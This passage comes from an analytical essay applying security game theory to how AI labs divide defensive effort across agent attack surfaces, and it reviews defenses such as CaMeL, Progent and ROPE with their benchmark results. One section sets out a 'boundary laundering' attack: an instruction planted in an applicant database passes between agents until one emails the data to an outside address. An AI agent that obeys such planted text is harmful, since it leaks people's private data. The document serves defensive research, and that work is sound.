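Suppose a lab puts one team in charge of web content and another in charge of memory, and judges each by the damage done through its own surface. Each team benefits when an attacker moves to the other's surface, so each has a reason to keep its own slightly better defended. Bier calls the result a "security race". Attack success rates end up lower than a single planner would choose, but the extra spending exceeds the damage it prevents, because part of it only diverts attacks from one surface to the other. With many similar surfaces, the waste has no upper limit, because the separate teams may keep spending where a single planner would spend nothing.

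A central budget doesn't fully solve this. Bier points out that federal agencies spend national money while counting only the costs and benefits in their own field, such as aviation. A lab can reduce the problem by judging every team on the total loss across the whole agent.

The bias reverses when protection also helps others. A company that cleans viruses off its computers protects everyone it exchanges files with, and Bier notes that some of them will rely on its efforts and do too little themselves. A system that limits the agent's permissions is this kind of protection. One team does the work of building it, and every other team's results improve. A lab organized by surface will therefore tend to put too much effort into each surface and too little into what they share.

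### The condition for a shared layer

A shared layer does for an agent what border defense, intelligence and counterterrorist operations do for the sites in the model by Powell. In the running example, let s be the effort spent on the layer and d its scale, which plays the same role as c does for a single surface. An attack has to get past both the surface's own defenses and the layer, so the remaining loss on a surface is

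L × exp(−x/c) × exp(−s/d).

Reducing the loss on one surface to 37% of its previous level takes c units of hardening. Doing this on several surfaces takes the sum of their c values if the lab hardens each one separately, or d units if it hardens the shared layer. The shared layer is therefore the better choice whenever d is smaller than the sum of c over the surfaces the lab is currently defending.

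Take d = 20, with 30 units to spend as before.

1. The first 6.9 units go to injection, as before, because its c of 10 makes direct hardening cheaper than the layer.
2. Injection and poisoning now have to fall together. Hardening them separately would take 10 + 20 = 30 units for each reduction to 37%, and the layer takes 20. The remaining 23.1 units go to the layer.
3. Both surfaces end at 50 × exp(−23.1/20), which is 15.8. Manipulation falls to 6.3 without any effort of its own.

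With the shared layer, an attacker who sees everything does about a third less damage than the worst remaining loss of 23.2 without it. The script that tries each surface a third of the time now causes an average loss of 12.6, down from 21.1 at best without the layer. Choosing between the earlier allocations required guessing how many attackers adapt, but this one does better than all of them against both adaptive and non-adaptive attackers.

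The advantage grows with the number of surfaces, because each new surface that needs defending adds its c to the sum and leaves d unchanged. A shared layer also helps when one surface is hard to protect. When poisoning was five times harder to protect, the minmax allocation only reduced the worst loss to 40.5. With the layer, the worst loss is still 15.8, because the plan allocates nothing to poisoning itself.

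This advantage can shrink if the layer takes a lot of effort to build before it protects anything, or if some attacks bypass it. In the example, the layer stops being worthwhile if that initial effort exceeds about 7.7 units, a quarter of the budget. If manipulation bypasses the layer, the remaining loss from manipulation stays at 20 until the lab defends against it directly. The best plan then puts 21.5 units on the layer, 6.9 on injection and 1.6 on manipulation, and the worst loss is 17.1. That is still well below the 23.2 expected without the layer, so a shared layer can be worth building even if it doesn't cover every surface.

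### Limiting what the agent may do

The simplest shared layer restricts the agent's permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) jointly with the US agencies CISA and the NSA and their counterparts in Britain, Canada and New Zealand (NSA, 2026). In one scenario from this guidance, an organization gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a single low-risk tool in the agent's workflow inherits all of that access and can change contracts and approve payments.

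The guidance recommends giving each agent the minimum permissions for its task, issuing temporary credentials for high-impact actions, and separating roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", so that the component that reads outside content is not the one that acts. It also recommends that a person approve actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, and that the system's designers, not the agent, decide which actions those are. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

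Many of these measures reduce the damage from a successful attack but not the probability that an attack succeeds. In the model, halving every L lowers the remaining losses exactly as much as halving every success probability. But the guidance contains no measurements, so a lab can't use it to estimate d.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" is a rule of thumb against combinations like the lethal trifecta. An agent should have at most two of the three properties within one session unless a person supervises it. The third property includes any power to change things, as well as the power to send messages out. The rule takes little effort to apply at the design stage, but it excludes an ordinary email assistant that runs unsupervised.

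Other systems enforce limits automatically. Progent, for example, allows only the tool calls permitted by a policy derived from the user's request. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent and nine other defenses against injections that a language model kept rewriting based on whether earlier versions had worked. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, Slack messages and travel bookings.

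### Keeping untrusted content away from powerful tools

Google DeepMind's CaMeL goes further and changes how the agent plans. It uses two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent will call and in what order. The second processes emails, web pages and other untrusted content, but can't call any tools. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks where every piece of data came from, and can block a tool call that would send data where it shouldn't go. An instruction hidden in an email may change the second model's output, but it can't add a step to the program the first model has already written.

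*ROPE*, a 2026 system that shares several authors with *AutoDojo*, also tracks the origin of data. It accepts a sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment, only if it traces back to the user. The table gives results from Ma and colleagues for an older and a newer OpenAI model. The attack success rate is the share of injection cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's task, and completion is the share of the user's tasks that the agent finished when there was no attack.

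| Defense | GPT-4o-mini: attack success | GPT-4o-mini: completion | GPT-5.4-mini: attack success | GPT-5.4-mini: completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 67% | 9% | 77% |
| Progent | 8% | 63% | 2% | 74% |
| ROPE | 4% | 60% | 2% | 67% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 26% | 2% | 53% |

Across the five models that Ma and colleagues tested, CaMeL kept attack success at or below 1.8%, but the agents completed only 26% to 53% of their tasks, compared with 63% to 90% when undefended. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), however, describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended agent. Different models and set-ups may explain part of the difference between the two findings. CaMeL has to write its program before it sees any tool's output, so it works badly unless someone has already documented the format of that output.

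Progent did much worse on open-ended tasks than on those in the table. On a second set of tasks, in coding, shopping and everyday assistance, completion fell from 47% to 7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 37% to 2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Many of these tasks let outside content determine the action, as when a user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, and Progent often derived a policy for them that allowed only reading. With ROPE, completion on the same tasks was 43% and 25% respectively, and attack success stayed below 3%.

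More capable models lose less performance under these restrictions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on systems of cooperating agents doing multi-step professional tasks. Task success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

The measured benefit also shrinks. In the researchers' separate test with fixed injections, GPT-5.5 never carried out the attacker's task even without CaMeL, and Fable 5 did so in 1.5% of cases. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as immunity, because stronger adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in a large red-teaming exercise. A lab with a strong model would therefore give up a known amount of usefulness for protection against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain. That trade can be reasonable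 for an agent that moves money, but it is much less reasonable for one that summarizes the news.

CaMeL also does little to stop manipulation. If a page leads the second model to treat one product as the industry standard, the summary will favor that product, and the program will deliver it to the user as planned. Poisoned training data could also corrupt the first model, whose plans the interpreter treats as trusted. The version of the example in which manipulation bypasses the layer is therefore more realistic for this kind of defense, and an estimate of d based on injection tests shouldn't be applied to the other surfaces.

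### One layer as a single point of failure

A lab that relies on one layer may lose most of its protection at once if that layer has a gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues found such a gap in CaMeL. They used it to protect all three agents in a system where one agent coordinated a database agent and a notification agent. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants and asked the system to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the message as its user's request and wrote a program that emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

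The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the receiving agent's planner never sees the data. In 949 attack cases per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. On the professional tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average. Attacks rarely got through the gap between agents in these tests, but an attacker who knew about it could target it every time.

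The running example shows how much the plan should change when the lab is unsure a layer will work. Suppose there is a 20% chance that attackers can bypass the layer completely, and the lab can't find out in advance whether they can. The table compares the worst remaining loss under three divisions of the 30 units.

| Plan | Effort on layer, injection, poisoning | Loss if the layer works | Loss if it fails | Expected loss |
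|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 0, 14.6, 15.4 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| Split | 13.9, 10.0, 6.1 | 18.4 | 36.8 | 22.1 |
| Mostly layer | 23.1, 6.9, 0 | 15.8 | 50.0 | 22.6 |

If the shared layer has a 20% chance of failing, splitting effort between it and the individual surfaces is best, though not by much. Below about 14%, the lab should keep the plan that relies mostly on the layer. As the chance rises from 14% to 33%, the lab should gradually move effort back to the individual surfaces, and above 33% it should put no effort into the layer. A lab that could not survive a loss of 50 would move effort back at a lower chance of failure.

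A second layer is another way to insure against failure. In the running example, if both layers always worked, there would be no reason to split effort between them, because all of it should go to the one with the smaller d. Atkinson and Kress (2023) reach a different answer in *Resource Allocation in Two-Layered Cyber-Defense* by modeling an attacker who also divides effort. The attacker must get through the outer and inner layers of a computer network undetected. If the defender puts a share x of its resources on a layer and the attacker puts a share y of its own there, the attacker gets through that layer with probability αy/(αy + x), where α measures how effective the attacker is there relative to the defender.

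If the attacker's division is fixed and known, the defender should put everything on one layer when αy differs between the two layers by at least 1. The defender should abandon the layer with the larger αy, because the attacker is much stronger there. If the two sides choose at the same time, the defender should always split, giving the outer layer a share of (α₂ + 1)/(α₁ + α₂ + 2), where α₁ refers to the outer layer and α₂ to the inner one.

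Suppose α is 3 on the outer layer and 1 on the inner. The defender should put a third of its resources on the outer layer and two thirds on the inner, and the attacker then gets through both 37.5% of the time. If the defender put everything on the inner layer, the attacker could pass the outer one with very little effort, use nearly all its resources on the inner one, and succeed almost half the time. Even a weak outer layer is useful because it forces the attacker to use some resources there.

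These calculations assume that the two layers fail independently. If the same trick defeats both, the second layer adds little. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends overlapping controls at every point where information enters or leaves the system, and such controls are less likely to share a weakness if they work in different ways. Two classifiers trained on similar injections would probably miss the same new one, but a rule about where data may go doesn't depend on recognizing an injection. CaMeL's optional data policies are rules of this kind, though Peters-Gill and colleagues left them switched off in their tests. The policies depend on a record of where each piece of data came from. In the attack on the job applicants' data, the system lost that record when the summary became part of the notification agent's instructions, so a policy about applicants' details could have missed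 the theft. Multi-CaMeL carries the record from one agent to the next, so the same policy can apply across the whole system.

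## The case for keeping the allocation secret

The minmax allocation and the shared layer are both designed for an attacker who sees the whole defense. But a lab can partly control what attackers see, and an attacker who doesn't know where the weak spot is has to guess.

A lab could hide three different things. Suppose it employs reviewers who can read only a small part of an agent's sessions.

- The day's assignment is the list of sessions that the reviewers will read today.
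- The probabilities behind the assignment are the policy that produced the list, for example one payment session in five and one search session in fifty.
- The total budget is the number of reviewers.

A lab can hide the assignment, the probabilities, or the budget and publish the rest. A company that announces random inspections without naming the day hides only the assignment. Hiding the assignment often helps, hiding the probabilities usually doesn't, and hiding the budget helps only in some circumstances.

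### One team and two surfaces

Suppose a lab has two attack surfaces and one team that can protect only one of them at a time. The team stops every attack on the surface it protects, while any attack on the other succeeds and causes the lab a loss of 1. If the attacker knows that the team always protects the same surface, it attacks the other one and the lab loses 1. If the lab instead chooses which surface to protect by tossing a fair coin each morning and keeps the result secret, the attacker picks the protected surface half the time, so the lab's expected loss is 0.5.

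The lab doesn't have to keep the coin's odds secret. An attacker who knows the coin is fair still can't expect more than 0.5. If the coin were biased and put the team on one surface 60% of the time, the lab's expected loss would rise to 0.6 once an attacker noticed. In a zero-sum game, the lab's best probabilities are ones it could safely publish, so only the assignment is worth hiding here.

The same reasoning works when the surfaces differ. Suppose the lab in the running example had one indivisible team instead of 30 units of effort. If the team always works on prompt injection, an attacker can use poisoning and cause a loss of 50. If it spends two thirds of its days on injection and one third on poisoning, in an unpredictable order, an attacker can expect to cause a loss of 33.3 through either of them and 20 through manipulation. This applies the minmax rule to days of protection instead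 of units of effort.

Blotto players randomize for the same reason. As Paarporn and Marden put it, anyone who can anticipate a fixed allocation can exploit it.

How much a lab gains from randomizing depends on how much protection half a team gives. If half a team gives exactly half the protection of a full team, the lab can openly split the team between the two surfaces every day and lose 0.5, the same as with the coin. If half a team gives 70% of the protection, the open split loses only 0.3, so the lab does better without randomizing. Randomizing is better when half a team gives less than half the protection. This is the case for human review, since a reviewer who reads half of a session may miss the attack in the other half. It is also the case for a filter that stops nothing until it is finished.

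### What public resources are worth

The General Lotto game puts a number on the difference between open and hidden defenses. Let the defender have a budget of X and the attacker a budget of Y, and suppose that both hide their allocations. In equilibrium the defender keeps this share of the total value:

- X/(2Y), if X is less than Y;
- 1 − Y/(2X), if X is at least Y.

*Reinforcement Strategies in General Lotto Games* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2024) extends the General Lotto game with resources that the defender places publicly in advance. Its example of a public resource is anti-virus software, whose capabilities attackers generally know, and its example of a hidden one is an intrusion detection system that the defender keeps moving. If all of the defender's resources X are public, the defender keeps nothing when X is at most the attacker's resources Y, and otherwise keeps a fraction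 1 − Y/X of the total value.

| Defender's budget (attacker has 1) | Share kept if all is public | Share kept if all is hidden | Public budget that would do as well as the hidden one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 8 |

Hidden resources are always worth at least twice as much as public ones. To see where the factor of two comes from, consider a defender whose budget, X, is at least as large as the attacker's. The best public allocation is proportional to the value of each surface. That rule did badly on the smooth curves of the running example, but it is right when whichever side commits more to a surface takes all of its value. The attacker needs only slightly more than the public amount on each surface, so taking a surface with a tenth of the total value needs just over a tenth of X, and each unit of attack captures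 about 1/X of the total value.

A defender who hides the allocation draws the effort for each surface uniformly at random between zero and twice the amount it would have placed there publicly. An attacker who sends just enough to beat the public amount now wins only half the time. Each unit of attack therefore captures, on average, 1/(2X) of the total value, wherever the attacker sends it.

The ratio is higher still when the defender's budget is smaller than the attacker's, and it grows without limit as the defender's budget shrinks. A weak defender who reveals its full allocation loses everything, but it wins occasionally if it keeps the allocation secret.

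A defender can get most of the benefit of secrecy by hiding only part of its resources. At equal budgets, the formula of Paarporn and colleagues gives the defender a share of 0.30 when a tenth of its resources are hidden, 0.46 when half are, and 0.5 when all are. When the defender has twice the attacker's budget, the shares are 0.65, 0.73 and 0.75. Most labs couldn't hide everything, because customers and outside researchers learn about permission systems and confirmation prompts by using them. But a few unannounced monitors behind the visible defenses could still help a lot.

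Public resources can also be cheaper. If they cost half as much per unit as hidden ones, and the defender can afford just enough hidden resources to match the attacker, the defender does best by spending two thirds of the money on public resources, which keeps 0.625 of the value. The best plan always includes some hidden resources, however cheap public ones become. Once public resources cost as much as hidden ones, there is no reason to buy them.

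All of these results depend on the winner-take-all rule. If an attacker who puts slightly more effort into a surface than the defender gains only a slightly better chance of success, knowing the defender's exact allocation in advance helps the attacker much less.

### When returns diminish smoothly

The running example has no such cliffs. An attacker can expect 23.2 whether or not they see the lab's minmax allocation.

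The blind attacker chooses injection one time in three and poisoning two times in three. The lab's best reply to that mixture is the minmax allocation, with a loss of 23.2. Any other allocation loses more, even if the lab keeps it secret. For example, the division that was best against the script would lose 26.3. The minmax allocation limits the loss to 23.2 even if the attacker sees it, and the attacker can inflict at least that much without seeing it, so keeping it secret gains the lab nothing.

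To find the right mixture, this attacker must know the damage on each surface, how quickly hardening works there, and which surfaces the lab's budget lets it defend. A real attacker might not know these things and pick badly. But under the minmax allocation even the worst choice, manipulation, yields 20, so secrecy can save the lab at most 3.2 per attack.

Secrecy is worth more to a lab that has divided its effort badly. If an attacker who would have studied the equal split had to pick a surface at random instead, the expected loss would fall from 36.8 to 24.8. This is a more realistic argument for secrecy than the one from Blotto games, because no lab knows its success curves well enough to be sure that it has divided its effort well. The reduction lasts only until attackers find the weakly defended surface by trial and error, and secrecy is a poor substitute for reallocating the effort.

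The defender in Bier's model limits its losses by steering attackers with visible defenses, and a lab that hides its entire allocation gives up that option.

### Hiding the size of the budget

So far we have assumed that the attacker knows how many resources the defender has. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) studies a defender who can disguise some of its resources, as police do with plainclothes officers. The defender can pretend to have fewer resources than it does, but not more.

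In one example, a small police station guards three districts, with one patrol on half of all days and two on the other half. When an attacker strikes an unguarded district, the police lose as much as the attacker gains, which is 12 in district A or B and 2 in district C. An attacker who meets a patrol gains nothing and does no damage.

First suppose that the station always reveals how many patrols it has, and that the attacker has watched long enough to know the probabilities.

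1. With one patrol, the station covers A half the time and B the other half. The attacker expects 6 in either district, so the station's payoff is −6.
2. With two patrols, it covers A and B each with probability 7/8 and C with probability 1/4. The attacker expects 1.5 in every district, and the station's payoff is −1.5.

Now suppose that a station with two patrols always puts one of them in plain clothes. The attacker sees a single patrol every day and can't tell the two cases apart. The station with two patrols covers A and B completely and leaves C empty. The attacker expects 6 from A or B on half of the days and nothing on the others, an average of 3. This is more than the 2 available in C, so the attacker goes to A or B and runs into a patrol on every two-patrol day. The station's payoff rises from −1.5 to 0 on two-patrol days and stays at −6 on one-patrol days.

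The disguise works because the attacker never thinks C is worth visiting, and this depends on how often the station is weak. If the station had two patrols on more than two thirds of days, the attacker would expect less than 2 from A and B and would turn to C, so leaving C unpatrolled would lead to losses.

Guo and colleagues then change one payoff. Stopping an attacker in C is now worth 8 to the police, while the attacker's payoffs stay the same. The game is no longer zero-sum, and the police might now welcome an attack on C. If the station with two patrols reveals both and keeps the same probabilities as before, the attacker is indifferent between the three districts, and a tiny shift in coverage is enough to make C the most attractive. The station stops the attacker there a quarter of the time, for an expected payoff of 8/4 − 2 × 3/4 = 0.5. Hiding a patrol still gives the station 0, because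 the attacker still goes to A or B, so revealing both patrols is now better.

In a zero-sum game of this kind, every type of defender provably does at least as well in any equilibrium with disguised resources as it would by committing in public. The defender can always use the coverage it would have committed to publicly, which limits the attacker's gain whatever the attacker believes. The attacker also has to choose one reply to several possible types of defender, and that reply may not be the best one against the defender it actually faces.

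The theorem doesn't guarantee a strict gain. When the possible budgets are so close that the defender would cover the same targets with any of them, there is an equilibrium in which the defender gains nothing from disguise. The police station gained because it could cover C in public with two patrols but not with one.

The same thing happens in the running example. Suppose attackers believe that a lab has 30 units, but one lab in ten secretly has 60. If its allocation were public, the lab with 60 units would put some effort into manipulation and bring all three surfaces down to 10.6. If it hides the extra 30 units, it can leave manipulation undefended and put everything into injection and poisoning, which brings those two down to 8.5. Attackers still avoid manipulation because they are probably facing an ordinary lab, and they expect only 20 from manipulation but 21.7 from injection or poisoning.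 The lab therefore loses about 2 less per attack by keeping the extra units secret.

Hiding extra units works as long as no more than about 22% of labs have them. A lab with 34 units would gain nothing by hiding the extra four, because 34 is just below the level at which manipulation needs any defense, and the lab would cover the same two surfaces anyway.

Guo and colleagues also measured how close to zero-sum a game has to be for secrecy to help the defender. They generated random games with 20 targets and between one and eight patrols, and set the defender's payoffs to a weighted mixture of the attacker's losses and unrelated random numbers. A weight of 1 on the attacker's losses makes the game zero-sum. On average, secrecy was better than public commitment only when that weight was above about 0.93. Defenders with far more or far fewer patrols than average gained most from secrecy, because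 the attacker had prepared for an average number.

The figure of 0.93 comes from random payoffs, which don't model any particular industry, so it shouldn't be carried over to AI agents. It does suggest that a fairly small difference in values can be enough to change whether secrecy is the better choice. Guo and colleagues argue that most security problems are close to zero-sum, and that this helps explain why police forces use plainclothes officers. A lab's conflict with the thieves and sellers who attack its agent may be further from zero-sum, since the lab would much rather have a seller try manipulation than injection.

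### Repairs that reveal a weakness

Red-teaming gives a lab private knowledge of its weak spots, and acting on that knowledge can reveal it to attackers. If a lab suddenly adds checks to its agent's long-term memory, attackers may conclude that the memory was vulnerable and attack it first.

*Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) models a defender who knows how vulnerable its sites are and allocates resources first. The attacker can't see the vulnerabilities but infers them from the allocation. The defender therefore faces a dilemma, because spending more on a weak site reduces the damage from an attack there but makes that attack more likely.

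An invented example shows the two effects. A successful attack through either web content or memory does 100 units of damage. The red team finds memory sound half the time and weak half the time. The lab has one spare team to assign, and attackers can see which surface it is assigned to.

- Attacks on web content succeed 42% of the time without the spare team and 40% with it.
- Attacks on sound memory succeed 30% of the time without the team and 20% with it.
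- Attacks on weak memory succeed 60% of the time without the team and 50% with it.

Suppose the lab follows the red team's findings and attackers know it. When memory is sound, the team protects web content. Attackers infer that memory is sound and attack web content, and the lab loses 40. When memory is weak, the team protects memory. Attackers infer this and attack memory despite the extra protection, and the lab loses 50. The average loss is 45.

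Suppose instead that the team always works on memory, whatever the red team found. Attackers learn nothing from seeing it there. They expect 35 from memory, the average of 20 and 50, and 42 from web content, so they always choose web content and the loss is always 42. The lab does better by ignoring its private knowledge, and its loss is 8 lower when memory is weak.

The example assumes that the lab keeps to its rule. In Powell's model the defender is free to depart from it. The defender still generally "pools" in equilibrium, allocating in the same way whatever it knows about its weaknesses, when an extra unit of effort reduces the risk at a weak site by no more than it would at a stronger one. The example meets this condition, since the spare team takes ten percentage points off the success rate whether memory is sound or weak.

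The result can reverse if extra effort protects weak sites more than sound ones. Suppose weak memory only lacks a simple check, and the spare team can cut the success rate of attacks on it from 60% to 10%. When the lab follows the red team's findings, attackers still infer that memory was weak, but they attack web content instead, and the lab's loss is 42. The loss is 40 when memory is sound, so the average is 41, slightly better than always working on memory.

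A lab should treat red-team findings differently in the two cases. A bug that one patch removes falls under the second case, and the lab should usually fix it even if everyone can see the fix. A surface that is weak because hardening barely works there falls under the first, as poisoning would in the running example if its c turned out to be 100 instead of 20. Conspicuous effort there would reveal the weak surface to attackers without doing much to stop them. The lab can avoid most of this dilemma if it can make the repair where outsiders won't notice it.

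### Secrecy over several periods

Powell's attacker strikes only once, whereas *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2009) covers repeated encounters, as when hackers probe a system before a successful attack. In each period the defender buys either short-term protection, such as police patrols, or lasting equipment that keeps half its strength in the next period. The defender then tells the truth about this choice, says nothing, or lies. Telling the truth is free, silence has a small cost, and lying costs more because the defender has to hide the facts and publicize a false story.

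In one numerical case, nine in ten defenders have ordinary patrols and one in ten has unusually effective ones. The target is worth 20, and each attack costs 6. An attack succeeds a third of the time against ordinary patrols and a fifth of the time against effective ones, so the attacker's expected gain before costs is 6.7 or 4, respectively. Attackers would therefore like to hit only the defenders with ordinary patrols.

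Both types buy patrols, so attackers couldn't tell them apart from a truthful announcement of patrols. In the first period, the defender with effective patrols always stays silent, and the ordinary defender does so a third of the time. A silent defender then has a 75% chance of being ordinary, and the expected gain from attacking it equals the attack's cost of 6. Attackers therefore sometimes hold back, which makes silence worth its cost to both types. If attacks cost 2, attackers always strike, and if attacks cost 8, they never do, so in those cases neither type has a reason to be secretive.

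Lying helps a different kind of defender, one for whom patrols are unusually burdensome, perhaps because its public dislikes them. Suppose one defender in ten is like this, and it buys equipment but announces patrols. An attack costs 8, and would gain the attacker 10 against new equipment but 6.7 against patrols. Since nine in ten announcements of patrols are true, the attacker expects to gain only 7 and stays away. The lie deters an attack in the first period, and the equipment still gives some protection in the second.

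How long secrecy or deception can work depends on what attackers learn afterwards. If they find out at the start of each period what the defender bought in the previous one, neither works for more than one period, because attackers compare the announcement with the facts and work out which type of defender they face. Zhuang and colleagues show that if attackers never find out, deception can in some cases continue through both periods of a two-period game. For an AI lab, the length of a period would depend on how quickly attackers could test its claims by probing the agent.

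Private information is essential to all of these results. Earlier work by Zhuang and Bier suggests that a defender with no private information should tell the truth, as long as truth costs no more than secrecy. Even with private information, Zhuang and colleagues describe equilibria with secrecy or deception as relatively rare in their model, although real defenders often keep secrets. This gap may be partly due to their method, which mostly left out randomized strategies. They also suspect that their modeled attackers are too clever. These attackers know the odds of facing each type of defender and draw every inference correctly, whereas a real attacker may believe a false announcement or fail to wonder why a defender is silent.

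## The case for announcing the allocation

A defender can influence where attackers go only by making its allocation public. Bier shows that, in the model where attackers see the defenses before choosing a target, the defender should prefer to announce them. It could announce the allocation it would have chosen in secret and do no worse, because attackers who know its situation would have worked out that allocation anyway. It may also find another allocation that does better once attackers can see it.

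In the earlier example of thieves and sellers, injection's success rate was stuck at 30%, and the lab did best to leave manipulation's at 16%. This kept the sellers on manipulation and the average loss at 16.6 per attack. The plan works only if attackers can see the success rates. If they can't, the lab has reason to lower manipulation's rate to 10%, which takes no extra effort. Sellers can predict this, so they choose injection, and the average loss rises to 30. Announcing the weaker defense therefore reduces the average loss by 13.4 per attack.

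The announcement also has to be credible. Once the sellers have settled on manipulation, the lab would want to quietly strengthen its defenses against it, so sellers will believe the published 16% only if they can test it or somebody they trust has.

### Where the publicity result fails

Bier's result assumes smooth, diminishing returns, so that the first unit of effort on a target does the most good. Air marshals don't fit this assumption because they can't be divided, just as the single team can't be divided between two surfaces. Visibly armed marshals might deter more attackers than hidden ones if there were enough for every flight, but there are too few, so it makes sense to hide which flights have them.

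The model also assumes that attackers know what every target is worth and learn nothing about its value from the defender's spending. A hacker looking for proprietary data often doesn't know which machine holds it, and heavy protection on one machine is a strong hint. The defender might then hide its spending, or conspicuously protect a machine with nothing on it. Similarly, a thief could work out which of an agent's tools has the valuable credentials by looking for unusually strict checks.

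Some attackers want a target more because it is well defended. Bier gives the example of hackers who take pride in breaking into the Department of Defense. People who break AI systems for the reputation may react to an announced defense the same way, and the model doesn't cover them.

Bier also allows for secrecy when the defender has divided its effort badly. Bier concludes from these exceptions only that some investments are worth announcing and others worth hiding, and that the model can't be used to tell which are which.

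Another difficulty is that steering depends on correctly guessing what attackers want. In *On the Value of Exposure and Secrecy of Defense System*, Nikoofal and Zhuang (2015) compare the advantage of moving first with the robustness of moving simultaneously. They find that a government that moves first may waste money on high-valued targets if terrorists value the targets much more than it believes. If terrorists value them much less, the government may suffer more damage because it left low-valued targets undefended.

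The plan can fail if the lab is even slightly wrong about what sellers gain. The lab assumed that they gain twice as much from manipulation as from injection. If they gain only 1.8 times as much, a manipulation success rate of 16% is too low to keep them from switching to injection, and the lab loses 30 per attack. Allowing for such an error only slightly increases the lab's loss. If the lab leaves the manipulation success rate at 20%, it loses 17.0 per attack instead of 16.6, and the plan works as long as sellers gain more than 1.5 times as much from manipulation as from injection.

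### Publishing the odds and hiding the draw

A defender whose resources are indivisible can still commit publicly by assigning them at random and publishing the odds. This is called a Stackelberg security game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves first. The defender commits to a random schedule, and the attacker watches long enough to learn the probabilities but doesn't know the day's draw.

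Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, describe the schedule by its coverage, the probability c that a given target has protection on a given day. The defender's expected payoff from an attack on that target is

c × (payoff if covered) + (1 − c) × (payoff if uncovered),

and the attacker's has the same form with the attacker's own payoffs. Coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. If the defender has K patrols and each can protect any one target, it can choose any coverage probabilities that add up to K or less. It picks the ones that give it the best result after the attacker has gone to the most attractive target.

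In these games, the attacker needs to know the odds but not what the defender values. Even so, the attacker may not have watched at all, because undercover officers are hard to observe and some attackers don't bother. A schedule designed to influence an attacker who is watching could work poorly against one who isn't.

Korzhyk and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the best schedule to publish is also an equilibrium strategy against an attacker who can't see it. The attacker must strike only one target, and any patrol that can protect a group of targets must also be free to protect just some of them. When both conditions hold, the defender doesn't need to know whether the attacker can see the schedule.

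1. When the attacker can't observe the schedule, the defender's equilibrium schedules are exactly those that minimize the most the attacker can gain. This is true even if the game isn't zero-sum.
2. The best schedule to publish also minimizes the attacker's best gain. Suppose it didn't. The defender could then find a schedule with more coverage on every one of the attacker's favorite targets, and trim it slightly so that they remained the favorites. It would do better wherever the attack came, so the original schedule wasn't the best one.

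Air marshals don't meet the second condition because they have to fly home, so covering one flight means covering another. Korzhyk and colleagues tested how much this matters by generating 1,000 random games with ten targets for each combination of settings. With one attack and patrols tied to groups of two or three targets, the published schedule failed to be an equilibrium strategy in fewer than 6% of games. It failed far more often with two or three simultaneous attacks.

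One of their examples has three targets, one guard and two simultaneous attacks. If the sensitive target is attacked without a guard, the defender loses 11 and the attacker gains 3. With the guard there, the defender loses 10 and the attacker gains 1. If either of the other two targets is attacked without a guard, the defender loses 3 and the attacker gains 2. With the guard there, neither side gains or loses anything.

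If the attacker can see the odds, the defender should guard the sensitive target two thirds of the time. That makes it no more attractive than the other two targets, so the attacker hits those instead and the defender loses 5 in total. If the attacker can't see the odds, the defender's equilibrium strategy is to leave the sensitive target open, because a guard there saves only 1. The attacker then always hits it, and the defender loses 12.5.

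The two schedules differ, and choosing the wrong one does more harm in one case than in the other. If the defender uses the publishable schedule and the attacker isn't looking, the attacker still hits the sensitive target, and the defender loses about 12.8 instead of 12.5. If the defender uses the other schedule and the attacker is looking, the defender loses 12.5 instead of 5. Someone attacking an AI agent can easily try several surfaces at once, so a lab can't count on the theorem. It might still find, as here, that wrongly assuming the attacker is observant adds less to its losses than wrongly assuming the attacker isn't.

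Los Angeles International Airport has scheduled road checkpoints and dog patrols this way since August 2007, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service adopted a similar system for flights. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues report in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (2010) that seven stops at the airport's checkpoints in January 2009 turned up firearms. They call this result encouraging but not conclusive.

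### Revealing part of the day's assignment

Even the draw may not be worth hiding completely. *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which the defender gains by revealing something about the draw to an attacker who has already picked a target.

A defender has nine marshals and twenty equally important flights to protect. If an attacker targets a flight without a marshal, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 2. If the flight has a marshal, the attacker loses 1 and the defender gains 1. If the attacker gives up, both get 0.

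1. Suppose the defender reveals only the odds. Each flight has a marshal 45% of the time, so the attacker expects to gain 0.1 and attacks. The defender's expected payoff is −0.65.
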